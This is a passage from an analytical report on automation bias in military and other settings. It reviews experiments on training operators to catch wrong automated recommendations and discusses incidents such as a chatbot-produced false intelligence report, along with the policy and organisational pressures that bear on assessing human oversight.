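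Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested 24 people, some of whom practised with an aid that sometimes gave wrong diagnoses. These trainees later checked diagnoses more carefully than those who had only been warned, but they did not watch the system more closely when the aid was silent. The researchers infer that people trust the alarm and the diagnosis separately, each according to its own record. They also note a conflicting result from 1996, in which distrust of one function spread to another function of the same system.

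The clearest evidence on wrong diagnoses comes from a larger experiment, *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), in which 88 engineering students learned to diagnose faults by hand and passed a test before they used the aid. All of them were told that the aid was highly reliable but imperfect, and that they should always check it. It gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and the mistake was obvious because the alarm stayed red after a wrong repair. The aid was then right either 5 or 20 times in a row before it gave a wrong diagnosis without warning.

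Nine of the 44 students who had met no earlier failure followed the final wrong diagnosis (20.4%), compared with two of the 44 who had met an earlier failure (4.5%). The difference is only just significant. An exact test gives a p-value of about 0.049, and one more error in the second group would have raised it well above 0.05.

| Failure met beforehand | Effect on a later missed alert | Effect on a later wrong diagnosis |
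|---|---|---|
| Missed alerts | 18% overlooked the first one, against 80% | None; 74% of all participants followed it |
| Wrong diagnoses | No closer monitoring while the aid was silent | More checking; in the larger experiment 4.5% followed it, against 20.4% |

The table suggests that air-defence crews who rehearse only wrong labels may still miss a threat that the software never flags. Only the Berlin group tested whether practice with one type of failure carries over to another, and it mostly did not. The table offers less evidence about new faults of the same kind, and none of these experiments tested whether a crew that has practised with friendly aircraft labelled as missiles would recognise a false track with no aircraft behind it. Hawley's worry that crews would learn only the anomalies of 2003 is therefore unresolved, and the Berlin results make it more plausible.

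### Looking without seeing

Most of the people who followed a wrong diagnosis had not checked it properly. In the 2008 experiment, students who caught the error had opened 89% of the relevant readings during the earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who missed it. This supports training people to check more.

Of the 11 students who followed the program's final wrong diagnosis in Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, five had already opened every reading that contradicted it. When the researchers stopped the program and asked what those readings had shown, four of the five seemed not to have taken the information in. After twenty correct diagnoses, people can start opening the readings out of habit.

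Requiring an operator to open the altitude readout will not help if she is in that state, and an assessor who counts opened readouts will still give her full marks. The trainer could instead have her say the altitude and what it implies before she accepts the label, for example, "Nine thousand feet and climbing, so it isn't attacking." Her answer would show whether she had understood the reading. The method is plausible, but these experiments did not test it, and saying the words could also become routine.

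Checking need not take much time. In the 2010 experiment, students who had experienced an early failure opened 97.4% of the relevant readings, compared with 92.0% for the others, and did not take measurably longer to decide. Both groups opened far more than the 60% recorded in the experiment two years earlier. The manual diagnosis test that everyone had to pass in 2010 may explain part of this increase, since people who can find a fault themselves know where to look. But the experiments differed in other ways, so the comparison is only weak evidence that manual skill makes people better supervisors.

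### The West Point cadets

Mosier's pilots were the only professional operators in the training experiments described so far. The Defense One report *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) presented a study of future army officers as evidence that military education makes people suitably sceptical of AI. The study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 US Military Academy cadets, tested in May 2025, with 702 members of the public in nine countries, who had taken the same test in 2022. The researchers chose members of the public who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

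Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail. They practised on five pictures with feedback and no time limit, then judged ten more with a limit of seven or ten seconds. After their first answer, they usually received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing, and decided at random whether the advice was right.

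To measure automation bias, they used AI advice on the five easier pictures, where participants could see every feature they needed.

| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, as a share of all analysed trials | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| The same, as a share of trials with wrong advice (estimated by a statistical model) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
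| Did not change to the AI's right answer, as a share of all analysed trials | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) |

The first row understates how often people followed wrong advice, because its denominator includes trials in which the advice was right. About half the advice was wrong, so counting only those trials roughly doubles the rates. The model behind the second row also adjusts for age, sex, practice score, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. Its 95% intervals are 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

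The third row probably includes many cadets who had no reason to change their answers. The researchers call the result algorithm aversion and conclude that the cadets were as reluctant as the public to take good advice. They say they selected cases in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but the number of trials matches the total for all easy pictures with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 pictures × 4/9 of the experimental conditions ≈ 524). If all of these were included, a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, saw the AI agree and kept her answer would count as rejecting good advice.

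The published 44% and 45% don't establish that the cadets and the public were equally averse to good advice. For a rough calculation, suppose half the advice was right and first answers were as accurate as during practice, when cadets scored 77% and the public 52%. The cadets would then have needed correcting in about 59 trials and kept their wrong answer in about 30 of them (half). The public would have needed correcting in about 382 trials and kept their wrong answer in about 304 (80%). On those assumptions, the cadets took good advice much more readily than the public. The true figures could be quite different, because practice had no time limit.

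### Did their training make the difference?

The cadets did better than the public, but the study had no group of untrained cadets, and nobody tested the cadets before their courses began. The paper acknowledges that it cannot prove training was the cause.

Skill at the task is an obvious alternative explanation. The public scored 52% in practice, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two options. People who can't tell the aircraft apart have no good way to judge the AI's answer, so they may as well follow it. The model adjusts for practice scores, but a score out of five is a crude measure of skill, so the adjustment probably doesn't remove all of the difference in skill.

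The cadets also changed their answers less often, regardless of who advised them. The rates are 6.5% for cadets and 11.6% for the public in the paper's text, but 14% and 23% in its tables. Either way, cadets changed their answers about 60% as often as the public, and people who seldom change their answers will seldom switch to a wrong recommendation. The cadets' reluctance might reflect justified confidence, military habits or stubbornness.

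Other differences are harder to assess. Fewer than half of the cadets the course director contacted completed the survey, which earned them a little course credit. Men made up 72% of the cadets and 43% of the public sample. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys, more than two years before the cadets took theirs. The researchers reply that the aircraft task had not changed and that most people still knew little about AI in 2025, but people's willingness to believe a machine may still have changed.

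One result suggests good judgement among the cadets. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as well tested, and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the public (11.7% and 11.4%). Paying attention to a system's test record is a sensible habit for operators, but it couldn't help in this experiment because the researchers had set the accuracy of the advice at random, regardless of the description.

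The cadets' lessons about AI are a less convincing explanation. They scored much higher than the public on an index of AI background, which combined knowledge, familiarity and experience. But in the statistical model, people with a higher score were no less likely to follow wrong advice.

Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, was more cautious than the headline, telling Defense One that the study suggests training "could be effective" and that the cadets' education probably doesn't represent that of the military as a whole. West Point could properly test whether training works by randomly assigning half of a class to take a course on AI advice in the autumn and the other half to take it in the spring, and examining everyone between the two courses.

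### A little knowledge of AI

Short courses on AI could even make some people more trusting of it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran the original version of the aircraft experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. They expected people with no background in AI to distrust it, people with a little to trust it too much because they overestimate what they know, and people with a lot to come closer to the right level of trust.

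The results fitted that pattern. People with the least background were slightly averse to the AI's advice. Those with a little more showed automation bias, which levelled off towards the top of the scale. So a lecture that moves soldiers from no knowledge to a little could replace aversion with automation bias.

The finding should not deter anyone from teaching the subject. Horowitz and Kahn compared different people at one point in time rather than following people as they learned. People who have used translation apps and voice assistants a lot may differ from others in many other ways. The index gave most of its weight to familiarity and everyday experience, and only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly, so the study provides little evidence about real experts. It also concerns AI in general, whereas a Patriot operator needs to know what her own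 software does when two tracks cross. Nobody has shown that this sort of knowledge makes people overconfident.

### Teaching Patriot crews to judge

The Army has tried to teach judgement more directly. Training before 2003 drilled Patriot crews in fixed procedures, and a decade later most courses still concentrated on technical knowledge of the equipment. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* (Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings, 2017) describes desktop exercises for new tactical control officers, who make most firing decisions, and their assistants. The exercises were meant to let beginners practise problems that experts usually learn to handle over a career.

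The team first asked experienced air defenders what kinds of event force a crew to make a decision. It then built those events into a fictional mission in which Patriot units protect friendly forces in the south-eastern United States. The trainee sees a radar picture that develops step by step, along with information about the mission, the enemy and the terrain. The program scores her decisions and takes her through a review. All the material is unclassified, so a unit can use it on ordinary computers without tying up a real console.

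Soldiers of an air-defence brigade at Fort Bragg tried the exercises and rated their own understanding and skills before and after. Their ratings rose in all 11 areas, and the rise was statistically significant in six. This suggests the soldiers received the training well, but people often feel more capable after a course whether or not they are. The ratings can't show whether the soldiers would catch more wrong classifications or recognise a fault that the exercises had not covered.

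Graves and colleagues also suggest that trainers may not need a faithful simulation of a classified system to teach decision-making. The soldiers' ratings support this only weakly because they don't compare the desktop program with a full simulator. A desktop exercise can teach someone to ask whether another radar shows the same track, but learning to find the right readout in eight seconds while two people are talking on the radio probably takes practice at a realistic console.

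Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) later interviewed 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators about what goes wrong when soldiers supervise the system, in *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*. The interviewees ranked eight problems by how badly each could damage a mission, with 8 as the most harmful.

| Problem | Average score |
|---|---|
| Incomplete understanding of how the system works | 6.9 |
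| Failing to take in and combine critical information | 5.6 |
| Not understanding one's own role in the tactical situation | 5.1 |
| Fixing on one piece of information | 4.8 |
| Losing track of what mode the system is in | 4.3 |
| Trouble identifying tracks | 3.8 |
| Automation bias | 3.0 |
| Managing settings and fire control at the same time | 2.8 |

Automation bias ranked second from last. The soldiers may be right that it is mostly a symptom of crews not understanding how the software produces its labels, which leads them to accept wrong ones. But people are poor judges of their own biases. The air-defence warrant officers, the branch's technical specialists, worried about automation bias more than the others did. The groups were too small for a firm comparison, but this difference fits the idea that soldiers need to know the system well before they see the danger.

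Drzymala and colleagues proposed seven training changes to build six skills: crew resource management, decision-making, interpreting data, situational awareness, operating the system and staying vigilant. They also defined supervisory control in terms a trainer can use. The operator should understand how the mission, the settings and her own role fit together, set the system up accordingly, monitor and interpret what it shows, respond correctly, and adapt when conditions are new. Adapting is the hardest of these to teach by drill, and it is the one that matters when the software fails in an unfamiliar way. The proposals are based on interviews, observation and earlier research, so they still need a trial with an untrained comparison group.

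Of the training methods, teaching crews how their system fails perhaps has the strongest argument behind it and the least direct evidence. An operator who knows that the software mistakes certain aircraft for anti-radiation missiles can focus her checks on tracks labelled as such missiles and accept other labels quickly. In principle this makes her better at telling good advice from bad, whereas a general warning may only make her warier. None of the experiments described above isolated this effect.

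### Too much distrust

Seeing the software fail also reduces trust in it. In the 2010 experiment, trust ratings fell sharply among students who saw a wrong diagnosis at the start. Their ratings were still low after five correct diagnoses and recovered slowly over the next ten, but never reached the level of the group that had seen no failure. A second failure lowered them again, though by less than the first.

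Lower trust did not obviously harm these students' work, because they could quickly check each diagnosis and accept it if it was right. An operator with ten seconds to respond to a missile does not have time to check. The Berlin researchers focused on how thoroughly people checked and whether they followed wrong advice. A course can improve both while making people worse at accepting correct advice.

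Operator B in the scoring example caught 8 of 10 errors and rejected 5 of 90 right recommendations. Suppose that after a course she catches 9 errors but rejects 12 right recommendations. A trainer who looks only at the errors she caught will report a success. But her sensitivity, d′, is still about 2.4, so she is no better at telling good advice from bad and has only lowered her threshold for overriding. If she screens baggage, and a wrong acceptance counts as 20 penalty points and a wrong override as 1, her total penalty falls from 45 to 32. If she defends a base against missiles and those weights are reversed, it rises from 102 to 241.

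Trainers can guard against this by including correct advice that looks suspicious, such as a true missile warning on an unusual path, and by giving feedback on those cases too. They should also show trainees a realistic record of the software's accuracy. Otherwise, someone who has seen five faults in an hour's practice may assume the real system fails that often.

### How long the effect lasts

The Berlin students took their tests on the same day as their practice. In the longer version of the 2010 experiment, those who had encountered an early failure were still checking more thoroughly after two hours. None of these experiments measured performance a week later or after six months of night shifts.

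*An Alternative Front End Analysis Strategy for Complex Systems* (Cobb, Brent and colleagues, 2014), a study of how the Army works out what to teach, lists skill decay, operators' lack of expertise and poor communication within crews as the three main concerns in research on Patriot training. It suggests that frequent missions in wartime might reduce errors of judgement, and that peacetime practice often falls short of that level.

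Ordinary missions, however, may be a poor refresher for catching the software's mistakes. If the software is right for months, the operator practises accepting its advice but rarely refusing it. In the Berlin experiment, trust rose over the first hour and a half among students who saw only correct diagnoses, but their error rate did not. Three of 22 followed a wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones, compared with six of 22 after five. The groups were too small to show that a longer run of correct advice does no harm.

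No study described here supports a particular refresher interval, so a rule such as "every three months" would be a guess. A large employer could look for a suitable interval by retesting different groups one, three and six months after training, using faults that none of them had seen. If each person faced a single wrong recommendation, detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 60% would take about 80 operators at each interval. Giving each person several wrong recommendations would reduce that number, but the first would make people more alert to the rest. A small unit would have to pool its results with those of other units.

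### A training sequence

The sequence below puts the better-supported methods in a workable order. Researchers have tested some of the steps separately, but nobody has tested the whole sequence.

| Step | What the trainee does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Work without advice | Identifies tracks from speed, altitude and IFF replies until she passes a test | Untested as a separate step; everyone in the Berlin experiments learned manual diagnosis first |
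| 2. Learn how the software fails | Studies what data it uses, which labels are least reliable and which check exposes each known fault | Untested separately; Patriot soldiers ranked poor system knowledge as the most harmful problem |
| 3. Learn how people fail | Hears about commission and omission errors and how to avoid them | Tested on students; fewer wrong instructions followed, no fewer events missed |
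| 4. Meet missed alerts | Works with software that sometimes fails to flag a threat, and learns the result | Tested on students the same day; helped with later missed alerts only |
| 5. Meet wrong recommendations | Works with software that sometimes gives a wrong label, and learns the result | Tested on students the same day; more checking and fewer wrong diagnoses followed |
| 6. State the evidence | Says what a readout shows and what it implies before she accepts or rejects | Untested; a written reminder to verify had no effect |
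| 7. Meet right advice that looks wrong | Practises accepting odd but correct labels, including some with no time to check | Untested as training |
| 8. Face new faults | Takes a test without feedback, containing faults that the course did not cover | Untested for new faults of the same kind |
| 9. Return later | Repeats steps 4 to 8 with fresh scenarios | Interval unknown |

The course needs both step 4 and step 5, because practice with one type of failure did not protect the Berlin students against the other. A trainer with only an afternoon could shorten the lecture in step 3 and keep these two. Steps 4 to 7 can share simulator sessions in which most of the advice is correct. Crews can add the spoken challenges from crew resource management once each member can find an error alone.

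A unit that adopts the sequence can evaluate it at little extra cost. Units rarely have enough simulators to train everyone at once, so they can draw lots to decide who trains first, then give the step 8 test to those who have finished and those still waiting. The comparison should include how often each group rejected correct advice, and the assessors should not know who has taken the course.

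## Organisational pressures and how to protect the assessment from them

Operators who have learned to check recommendations return to units where the commander may instead track how fast a crew clears its queue, how often it uses the software, or how many of its members hold a certificate. Any of these measures can discourage operators from challenging recommendations and can also distort the test of whether they do.

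### How pressure reaches one operator's score

Suppose an analyst has to clear 40 files in an eight-hour shift, which allows 12 minutes for each, and a proper check of a doubtful file takes 25. Every such check puts her 13 minutes behind. If her appraisal lists files cleared but not errors caught, she loses marks for checking even when she finds a mistake. An assessor who copies the 12-minute limit to make the test realistic will penalise checking in the same way.

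Some employers now assess staff on whether they use AI. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, published a memo telling staff that their performance and peer reviews would include questions about AI use. Two months later Business Insider reported that Julia Liuson, who ran Microsoft's developer division, had told managers to consider employees' use of AI tools when judging their performance. Neither case involved people who approve weapons, and an appraisal question is milder than a quota. The effect of a usage target on an operator depends on what counts as use. If a recommendation counts as used only when she accepts it, every override lowers her figure, and the target is in effect a target for agreement. She can meet the target and still reject the advice if opening the recommendation is enough to count.

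Short postings affect the people who set the targets as well as the operators. If the software makes one dangerous mistake in a unit every three years on average, a commander who stays for two years has about an even chance of never seeing one. He can take the credit for fast work while his successor deals with the accident. An assessor who needs four sessions to judge an operator may get only two before she moves. Short postings also create pressure to certify operators early. In a two-year posting, qualifying after 15 months instead of nine cuts a soldier's useful time from 15 months to nine.

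Commanders report to their superiors how much of their unit is fit to fight, and one operator's failure can leave a whole crew incomplete. If each crew has three posts that require a certificate, and one operator in ten fails at random, only about 73% of crews will be complete. A commander who has promised 90% can meet that figure only if no more than about 3.5% of operators fail, so he has a strong motive to ask for an easier test or a quick retake. Leonard Wong and Stephen Gerras of the US Army War College reported in 2015 that officers routinely signed for training that had not taken place, because the Army required more training than they had time for. They were not studying automation, but a session with planted errors would compete for the same time.

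Fear of blame can discourage overrides even when nobody sets a target. An override usually leaves a record with one name on it, while a wrong acceptance may never come to light. Accepting bad advice can still bring punishment, as the reprimand recommended for the Patriot tactical director showed. Suppose the punishment is the same for both mistakes, but the unit discovers every wrong override and only one wrong acceptance in ten. An operator who cared only about protecting herself would then override only if she were at least 91% sure that the advice was wrong. She would apply this threshold even when screening baggage, although it is close to the one worked out earlier for a missile crew facing a ballistic attack.

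Operators can get into trouble even when they override a system correctly. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a computer's warning of an American missile launch to be false and did not pass it up the chain of command. Petrov later said his superiors reprimanded him for failing to fill in the log.

Paperwork can bias decisions in either direction. If only a refusal needs a written explanation, a busy official has a reason to approve. On 28 September 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, signed a memo to get anti-drone equipment to units faster. According to Executive Gov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a joint task force. The memo concerns officials who approve equipment, not operators who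 judge tracks, and the Pentagon later reissued it (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

By contrast, the Pentagon's rule on software written with AI, in force since 8 September 2026, holds developers fully accountable for the AI-generated code they accept (MeriTalk, *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*). The rule treats such code as unverified and requires a person to review and approve any change to safety-critical functions. A programmer could still approve code without reading it, and she would be caught only if somebody examined the approvals.

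### The Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy

On 9 January 2026, Hegseth made speed and adoption official measures across the US military. In an AI strategy memo issued by the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, he told senior leaders to become an "AI-first" force and to "measure and manage cycle time and adoption rates as decisive variables". Seven projects report their progress every month, including one that develops AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike.

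The chief digital and AI office has to create measures of each system's use and contribution to the mission, and future funding will depend mainly on those measures. Exercises that do not "meaningfully incorporate" AI face a budget review. Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

The memo requires less of individual soldiers than this language suggests. It promises AI models to some three million military and civilian staff and ends by calling for "AI fitness standards" across the force, but it doesn't define those standards or set anyone a personal quota. Pressure on individuals could come through the budget. If an exercise needs AI to keep its funding, its organisers have a reason to cut the scene in which the right decision is to ignore the AI, even though the memo doesn't tell them to cut it.

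The Pentagon can easily count how many staff use GenAI.mil, its website for reaching commercial chatbots, but these counts don't distinguish staff who verify every answer from those who paste every answer into a report. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) reports that the Pentagon mandated the site's use. It opened in December 2025 with free training, which *Pentagon taps Google Gemini, launches new site to boost AI use* (Federal Times, 2025) describes as meant to build employees' confidence in the tools. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) gives the total reached by July. By September, about half a million people were what *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026) calls "power users".

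The office that has to speed up adoption also designs the measures of its success. Its staff may do this honestly, but any bad news they reported would be about their own work. Hegseth's memo adds to the worry because it lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate, although the sentence can also be read as an order to remove whatever slows testing down. A programme manager could cite the memo for either reading, and the two would have opposite effects on an assessment.

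Hegseth also wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. If a unit tests an analyst once a month and pools four sessions, she may have worked with four different models. Her score then combines her responses to all of them, and what she learned about the first model's faults may be out of date. The assessor should record the model version at each session and test for both old and new faults after every update. This applies more to chatbots than to Patriot's classifier, which is not part of a commercial AI vendor's monthly releases.

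### A false report about a Chinese ship

In the CNN article *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (September 2026) wrote that an intelligence report produced by an analyst and a chatbot had circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. The report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

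An analyst at Special Operations Command put details of a Chinese ship's manifest into a chatbot, which combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. Four people familiar with the episode told CNN that armed personnel were preparing to board and military aircraft were already in the air, according to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*.

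Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the intelligence and found that an analyst had prepared the report with AI and that the chatbot was wrong about the cargo. One source called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". Keating points out that nobody outside knows exactly how officials discovered the error, so the check may have been a routine step before any boarding, or one officer's suspicion may have prompted it. CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial one, and neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific branch of Special Operations Command answered its questions.

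Keating considers the case close to a textbook example of automation bias. It probably is, though that depends on whether the analyst had evidence that contradicted the chatbot. The manifest might have been such evidence, or it might have been as ambiguous to a person as it was to the software. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad officers failed to question their sources long before AI. She thinks AI makes it easier for them to be confident and harder to see where the data came from.

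The people who received the report were operators too, in that they had to accept or reject a machine's output. They may not have known this, because the standard format made the chatbot's guess look like any other finding. Training in automation bias doesn't help a commander who thinks a person wrote the assessment. An exercise could give officers several finished reports, some true and some false, and score whether they ask for the underlying source before acting. At least one of the true reports should need a quick response, or the officers will learn to stall.

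The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that some intelligence officials told CNN that AI had led to demands for faster reports, and that analysts and officials said there was no single set of rules for using it. In Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a Romanian account of the same story, several sources say that younger analysts are more inclined to trust the tools. One source said the error was not the first of its kind. These accounts come from unnamed people and give no error rates, so they can't show whether analysts with AI make more mistakes than analysts without it.

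Experience may not protect people for long if the employer rewards output. Defense One (2026) published a warning that AI tools can discourage experienced analysts from following the hunches they need to spot rare exceptions. An employer that counted AI use would have credited the analyst who wrote the false report with two uses, and would have recorded the officials' decision to stop the boarding only as a delay.

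### Disputed reviews in Gaza and Iran

The argument over Lavender, Israel's target-listing system in Gaza, is largely about how long people spent checking each name. In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine published interviews with six intelligence officers. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. Keating repeats the magazine's report that personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp", despite evidence that the system was wrong up to 10% of the time.

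The Israeli military rejected this account. It denied using AI to identify terrorists, described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. Both sides could be partly right, because analysts may be ordered to examine every target without being given enough time to do so. Six officers may not be representative of everyone who did the work, and a military accused of killing civilians has a reason to describe its rules rather than its practice. Records of how long analysts spent reviewing each target would help settle the question, but none are public.

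If the officers' figures are right, one person could clear 180 names in an hour, about 18 of them wrong. If a check that could expose a mistake takes ten minutes, the same 180 names would need 30 hours. Selection and training can't make up for that difference, so an assessor who finds reviewers clearing 180 names an hour should report a staffing problem rather than grade the reviewers.

The Minab case is less clear. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, a US strike hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. American forces were using Maven, a command system made by Palantir, and hit about 1,000 targets that day. The Washington Post reported that they had used Anthropic's chatbot to identify about that many targets.

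People briefed on early findings told CNN that US Central Command had drawn up the coordinates using old Defense Intelligence Agency data, which did not show the school. Military Times reported that the inquiries came to focus on whether a person had verified the target, and that there was still no official answer. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign who blame humans. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a missed note that identified one target as a school.

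These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest, because people may have left a record out of date, software may have passed it on, and a reviewer may have approved it. None of the accounts establishes what Maven recommended or what the reviewer saw, so nobody can yet say whether automation bias was involved. According to Keating, Bloomberg later reported that Palantir had changed the system to re-examine its underlying intelligence before making a recommendation. That may help, but a reviewer should not treat it as an independent check, since the system could rely on the same outdated record both times.

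A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If each needed a 15-minute check, the work would take 250 hours, which is an eight-hour shift for about 31 people. Planners may have verified many of the targets before the war began, which would reduce the work. An army could find 31 people, but finding 31 who know how to do the check may be harder. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's AI work, said targeting had withered as a career field over two decades of counterterrorism. He also said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

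Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that witnesses at a congressional hearing that September argued that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of such decisions. In October Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, warned that AI was shortening the time between identifying and striking a target while the role of human judgement shrank (Global Issues, *AI on track to 'crowd out' human decision-making in warfare*, 2026). Assessors could respond by planting an error of the kind suspected at Minab. The file would look sound and the recommendation would follow from it, but it would contain a single fault, a date that the reviewer has to notice.

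### What the rules require

Four sets of rules bear on the people who supervise such systems, and none is known to require proof that they catch errors.

The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which governs autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted in AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The directive also calls for realistic testing of weapons, and for training so that operators understand what a system can and can't do. A service could meet the training requirement with a course and a certificate, without having to show how many wrong recommendations the graduates reject.

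That text is due to change. In June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the new version every year, according to *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026). He also ordered a curriculum on AI's capabilities and limitations for national security staff. The deadline passed in early September, and the new version was still unpublished late that month. The directive's scope matters as much as its wording, and Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that people can't agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon. The chatbot in the Chinese ship case was not a weapon, so a directive about weapons would not have covered it.

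The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. States that endorse it say they will train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits, make judgements that fit the context and reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration addresses the right problem, but it is not legally binding, and a state can claim to have complied after giving a lecture. The students in Skitka's experiment still followed many of the wrong instructions after a lecture.

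Governments negotiating at the UN in Geneva agreed on basic elements of a definition of lethal autonomous weapons in September 2026, according to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026). The Washington Post reported that American and Russian diplomats had rewritten the text in about the last 15 hours of the talks. Segye Ilbo's *미·러 주도로 빠진 ‘AI 무기 안전장치’…유엔 자율무기 규제 ‘후퇴’ 논란*, a Korean summary of that report, says the text lost a requirement that the weapons work predictably and reliably, a duty to consider ethics, and human review, before an attack, of targets selected by AI. The account rests on unnamed sources, and neither government commented.

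Even the deleted clause reportedly called only for a review, which a person can carry out in a few seconds without examining anything. The text is not binding. A conference on 16–20 November was due to consider what could form the basis of a future agreement, according to *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* (Travers, 2026). Much of the software discussed here would fall outside such an agreement, because a system that recommends a target and leaves the decision to an operator is not an autonomous weapon under the Red Cross definition that Outlook India cites.

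Article 14 of the EU's AI Act has the most detailed wording. Companies that make high-risk systems must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. For some systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Another article requires employers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. They may eventually cover a radiologist's software, but not an air-defence console, because the Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. They also require only that oversight be possible, so a hospital would not have to show that its radiologists reject wrong suggestions.

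An organisation that wants proof that its operators can judge automated recommendations has to require it in its own rules. It can bar anyone from supervising a system without recent assessment results that show how they responded to both correct and incorrect recommendations.

### The case for rewarding speed and adoption

People who push for adoption have a serious argument, because a sound system can't save lives if nobody uses it, and those losses rarely lead to an inquiry. The aid in Skitka's study improved overall results even though it was imperfect. In his anti-drone memo, Hegseth asks commanders to weigh the danger of delay alongside the danger of using the equipment, which seems right when a drone is approaching. American officials also fear falling behind China.

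Challenges also take time. In a hypothetical case, a crew receives 100 warnings of ballistic missiles, 99 of them true. Checking each warning takes ten seconds and exposes the false one, which prevents a mistaken launch, but the delay lets two of the real missiles through. If the mistaken launch would only have wasted an interceptor, the crew should not have checked, but it would be rewarded under a rule that credits every challenge.

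A usage target can make sense in the first months, because people who never open a tool can't learn where it fails. It does less harm if it counts opening the tool and leaves operators free to reject the recommendations. The January strategy calls for measures of mission impact as well as usage, so the office that writes them could count wrong recommendations that operators stopped and right ones that they acted on in time. Similarly, the anti-drone memo treats delivery of a system as a success only once trained people can use it lawfully and safely.

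The argument for speed is weakest when people use it to justify not testing operators. A test that scores both kinds of mistake will show whether operators really do lose more lives by hesitating than by trusting the software.

### Safeguards and how people get round them

The person who runs the assessment should not answer to anyone whose budget or promotion depends on the result. Independence alone is not enough, so the assessor should also be able to withhold a certificate until the operator has retrained. DOT&E was independent of the Army when it found Patriot training inadequate, but the programme went on.

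A manager who can't influence the assessor may still influence the test. He can cancel awkward events as too expensive, ask a friend in the assessment team for the scenarios, or send his best crew. The assessor can choose the crews by lot and keep the scenarios from the unit. Her report should list every cancelled event and who asked for the cancellation.

Separate scores for right and wrong advice help only if managers don't merge them afterwards. The scores also depend on who decides which advice was wrong. After a bad session, a commander may argue that the errors his crew missed were "ambiguous" and should not count. The assessor should decide the correct answer for every track beforehand and try the scenarios on other operators, so that any disagreement about the answers comes up before anyone has a stake in the results. The number of errors should also vary between sessions, and occasionally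 be zero, because an operator who has heard that sessions contain about ten may accept all further advice once she has found ten.

Operators also need to know that they won't be disciplined for a reasonable but mistaken challenge. Whether a challenge was reasonable depends on the evidence at the time, and people who know how a case ended find it hard to ignore the outcome. Reviewers should therefore see the log only up to the moment of decision, without the outcome. They should judge a mixture of overrides and acceptances, because if they saw only overrides, they could infer what someone was worried about.

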